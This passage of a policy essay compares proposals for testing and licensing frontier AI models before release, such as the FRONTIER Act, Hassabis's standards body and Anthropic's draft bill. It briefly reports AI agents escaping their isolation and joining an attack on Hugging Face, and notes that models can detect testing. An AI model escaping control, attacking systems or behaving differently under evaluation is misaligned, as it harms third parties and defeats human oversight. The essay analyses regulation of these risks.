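This is some evidence against the view that companies release whatever they build. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results, and it could change its mind without asking anyone. It is also hard to know how often developers get a similar result and release the model anyway, since they have little reason to announce it.

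### Who has to prove what

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis makes passing necessary but doesn't say whether it would be sufficient, so passing could be either an eligibility or a qualification condition in Feinberg's terms.

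Some members of Congress also want a check before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval for advanced models, based on the work of independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would assign the review to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

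Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The comparison doesn't make clear whether developers would have to show that their models are safe or the agency would have to show that they aren't. Aviation law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but an agency that could only block models might allow every release unless it found a reason to object.

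The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, puts more of the burden on the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would continually assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An unfavourable assessment wouldn't itself block a release. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The developer could then demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the suspension.

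Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would require more reporting of incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

Anthropic's own draft bill would make it harder still to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. This gives officials much less power than the FAA has over aircraft. Anthropic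 would be subject to the law, so it has an obvious interest in a high threshold. The Fable 5 suspension also gave it a legitimate reason to want a judge involved.

Depp would not require any permission. He thinks developers should present an assurance case, his term for a safety case, to customers, auditors and insurers, who can challenge it. The government could demand evidence about systems it buys, and courts would deal with fraud, negligence and other wrongs after they happened.

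| Proposal | Who has to prove what | To whom | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body, once passing is compulsory | The developer, that its model passes the tests | The standards body | No release in the United States |
| MONITOR Act | The developer, that its model merits approval | A new federal regulator | No release |
| American AI Security Act | The developer, that it has carried out the NSA's recommendations | The government | Release if the government misses its deadline |
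| Amodei's agency | The developer, if the rules follow aviation; the agency, if it only has a power to block | The agency, or a court reviewing its decision | Depends on the rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An administrative hearing, then a federal court | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, that there is a near-term risk of great harm | A federal judge | Release goes ahead |
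| Depp's proposal | The developer, that its safety claims are sound; an injured person, that someone is liable | Customers and insurers; a court | Release goes ahead if the developer wants it |

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the president has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

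### When the evidence is unclear

Suppose testing leaves a 10 per cent chance that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A regulator that must be 95 per cent sure a model is safe before approving it would refuse this one, but a judge who would block the release only if the model more likely than not had this ability would allow it.

Which of them is right depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as withholding a safe one, withholding is better when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + L). For the first hospital in the triage example, L was four, so the threshold was 20 per cent. The judge's threshold of 50 per cent would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. If L is 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so even the cautious regulator is too lenient.

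The American bills are less lenient than this comparison suggests, because the government would have to prove only that there is a risk, not that the harm will probably happen. A judge might well decide that a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic is a foreseeable, near-term risk. The FRONTIER Act likewise refers to a "material" risk. Whether a 10 per cent or 1 per cent chance counts as material could matter more than which side has the burden of proof, so legislators should settle it before the first case reaches court.

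One practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, its training records and the people who built it, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else. If the government bears the burden instead, it needs another way to get that evidence. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers see unredacted records at any time. Gottheimer doubts that outside testers can replace government reviews, because the testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. His point is persuasive for biological weapons, where the best test questions may be secret.

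Doubts about a model can also outlast an order against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of imminent risk. If investigators still didn't know whether the model was dangerous, the developer could put it back into use, whereas a rule requiring the model to pass first would make the developer keep waiting.

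### Whether an imperfect test is worth requiring

Opponents of requiring models to pass before release say the tests aren't good enough. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and Depp argues that no finite set of tests can show how a model will behave with every user, prompt and tool. Both points are correct, but they don't show that testing is useless.

Suppose developers submit 20 frontier models in a year, and two are dangerous. A mediocre test blocks one of the dangerous models and two of the 18 safe ones. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the test prevents 100 units of harm and causes two, so it is worth having even though it misses half of the dangerous models.

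Depp also objects that a certificate can give false assurance. He expects companies to advertise their certificates as proof of safety, and Hassabis gave him some support by telling Axios that being tested would be a "pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". If users relaxed their own precautions because a model had passed, the dangerous model that got through could do more harm than it would have without a certificate. If it did twice as much, the benefit of the test would disappear.

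That much extra harm seems unlikely for the dangers Hassabis has in mind. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon doesn't care whether the model is certified, and the potential victims wouldn't be checking its certification. Misplaced trust is a more serious worry for everyday uses. A hospital might see that a model has passed government tests and assume it can triage patients, although the tests covered only weapons and cyberattacks. Certificates should therefore state which dangers the examiners tested for.

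Depp also fears that an injured person could lose the right to sue because the government had approved the model. That is a good reason to draft the law carefully, but a legislature can require a test without protecting companies that pass it. Voluntary testing can also mislead people. A company could truthfully say it had submitted its model under the June order, and customers wouldn't know what that meant while the scheme remained unpublished.

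A test before release has a different weakness, because a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. About 700 of the OpenAI agents that escaped their isolation in July 2026 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't released the main model behind them, so a test required only for release would have come too late.

Some of the bills cover internal use better than others. The SAFE draft would have evaluators test models before companies deployed them internally, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill also excludes incidents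 during structured testing, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. If the aim is to prevent this kind of harm, a developer should have to pass before letting a model act with little supervision, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

### What it costs to refuse a safe model

Refusing to approve a safe model can also leave people in danger. The Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to find and fix flaws in software, which a hospital's security team would also want it to do. Keeping the model from attackers also kept it from defenders. A regulator that considers only how a model could be misused will refuse too many models.

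Supporters of a required pass can reply that a refusal is easier to correct than a release. A developer that is refused can improve its model and apply again. But if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no authority can recall them.

This reply is much stronger for models with published weights than for models that run on a company's own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide overnight. Releasing a dangerous model does less harm on average if the company can switch it off like this once somebody notices the problem. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access it can withdraw. Some harm could still happen before anyone noticed, and switching a model off wouldn't erase instructions it had already given.

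Deadlines limit the harm from delay, but under Gottheimer's bill, a government that fell behind would have to allow the release of models it hadn't finished examining. A shortage of staff could cause as many false passes as a bad test. Congress could reduce this risk by funding enough examiners, or by replacing automatic release with a right for developers to ask a court to order a prompt decision.

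An American refusal also has less effect if foreign companies can release similar models. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model, wherever it comes from, but he doesn't explain how the United States would make Chinese developers submit theirs. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, refusing the American one delays the danger by only six months. Defenders could use that time to repair software. The delay would help less against a biological weapon, since six months is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

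### Who could afford to apply

A required test costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. Depp cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. On this view, the leading AI companies may support licensing partly because it would keep out competitors.

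A shortage of examiners could do the same. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months and rejected engineers never learn why. It recommends that Congress require assessors to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for refusals. It also suggests letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, so they could leave a slow or unreasonable one without repeating a year of work.

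Most of the proposals try to spare small companies. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These exemptions answer much of the objection, though a growing company would eventually reach the threshold and have to find an assessor.

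But a small company can build a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with little revenue that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a verifier. Such exemptions help small companies enter the market, but they also make it easier to release a dangerous model without an outside check.

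A better solution would be to choose which models to test based on their capabilities, and to pay for the tests with a levy on the largest developers. A start-up with a very capable model would then have to take the test but wouldn't have to pay for it. A central fund would also make the examiners less dependent on the companies they examine, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat. The start-up would still lose time, and a month's delay can matter a great deal to a company running out of money.

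### Whether anyone can certify a general-purpose model

Some critics think no regulator can properly certify a general-purpose model because nobody knows how to test one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, raises a version of this problem with a federal framework that OpenAI has proposed. It says the framework's main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist".

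If Congress required the most capable models to pass before anyone had a good test, the regulator would have two bad options. It could refuse every model because no developer could prove safety, which would amount to a ban, or approve every model because the available tests found nothing wrong, which would give people the false assurance that Depp fears.

Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Depp argues more broadly that much of the knowledge a regulator would need doesn't exist yet, and that companies discover it by trying different safeguards and seeing what goes wrong. A licensing rule could therefore require only the best practice known when it was written.

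This argument works well for mistakes that people can survive and learn from. If a model gives poor answers to a bank's customers, the bank can complain, change supplier or sue. The argument is much weaker for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The victims aren't the developer's customers, so they can't negotiate the terms of its assurance case, and the first mistake could do great harm. Depp's market might therefore produce good evidence about the dangers buyers care about and too little about dangers to everyone else.

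A certificate can also cover less than general safety. An examiner might report that a team of experts with certain skills spent 30 days trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon and failed. Examiners can establish that today, and it is useful evidence if the team is good at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. So the lack of a general safety test is a decisive objection to certifying a model as "safe", but not to requiring examiners to look for a few specific dangers.

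Hassabis partly avoids the problem by making the test voluntary until it has been shown to work. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the companies that pay for the body might prefer to delay that decision. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that the outcome of voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Congress could instead require testing now but not require models to pass until later. Developers would have to let outsiders examine their most capable models before release, and the government could block a release if examiners found a material risk of catastrophe. Examiners would meanwhile learn which tests work. This seems better than a voluntary system, because developers with something to hide are the most likely to decline. Some dangerous models would still be released because nobody could yet show that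 they were dangerous.

### Authorising a use instead of a model

A hospital that wants to use a model to sort patients doesn't need to know whether the model is safe for every purpose. *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes authorising AI systems for particular uses and compares this to licensing surgeons. Nobody can explain exactly how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. Her right to operate rests on exams, supervised practice and monitoring of her results, and it covers only surgery.

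Under this proposal, a model could be allowed to draft routine letters but not to diagnose patients on its own. Each sensitive use would have a "deployer of record", a named organisation responsible for it. A hospital that downloaded a free model and used it for triage would need its own authorisation, even if another hospital already had one for a different task.

Certifiers can more easily choose a suitable test for a single use. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but a certifier has to observe a triage system's results on patients. Decisions about credit or employment must be accurate, and the people affected also need reasons and a way to appeal. Combining all of these requirements in one test of the underlying model would make little sense.

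Authorising every use separately would be expensive, so it makes sense only where mistakes could do serious harm. It would also work badly for AI agents that move between tasks. An office assistant might draft a letter, change a patient's appointment and pay a bill within ten minutes, and it isn't obvious how many authorisations that would require.

A more serious problem is that criminals don't apply for authorisation. Someone who wants to attack a power station will use whatever model is available, no matter how carefully regulators reviewed its use in hospitals. To prevent this, a regulator has to examine the model itself or control who gets access to it.

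The two approaches can work together. A regulator could test the most capable models for a few dangers that don't depend on a legitimate user's setting, such as help with biological weapons, and leave triage accuracy to a separate test. The EU already has different rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, though it doesn't require a frontier model to pass a test before release.

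Developers can also authorise particular users, as Anthropic did when it gave selected partners access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Power companies and hospitals could use such a model to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. This avoids a choice between full release and refusal. But whoever selects the partners also decides who must wait for protection, and an organisation that is turned away has as much reason as a developer to want published criteria and an explanation. Even an appeal might not be enough for a hospital in Johannesburg, because Hassabis's plan, according to TechCentral, gives no African government a voice in the body that would decide which models reach its market.
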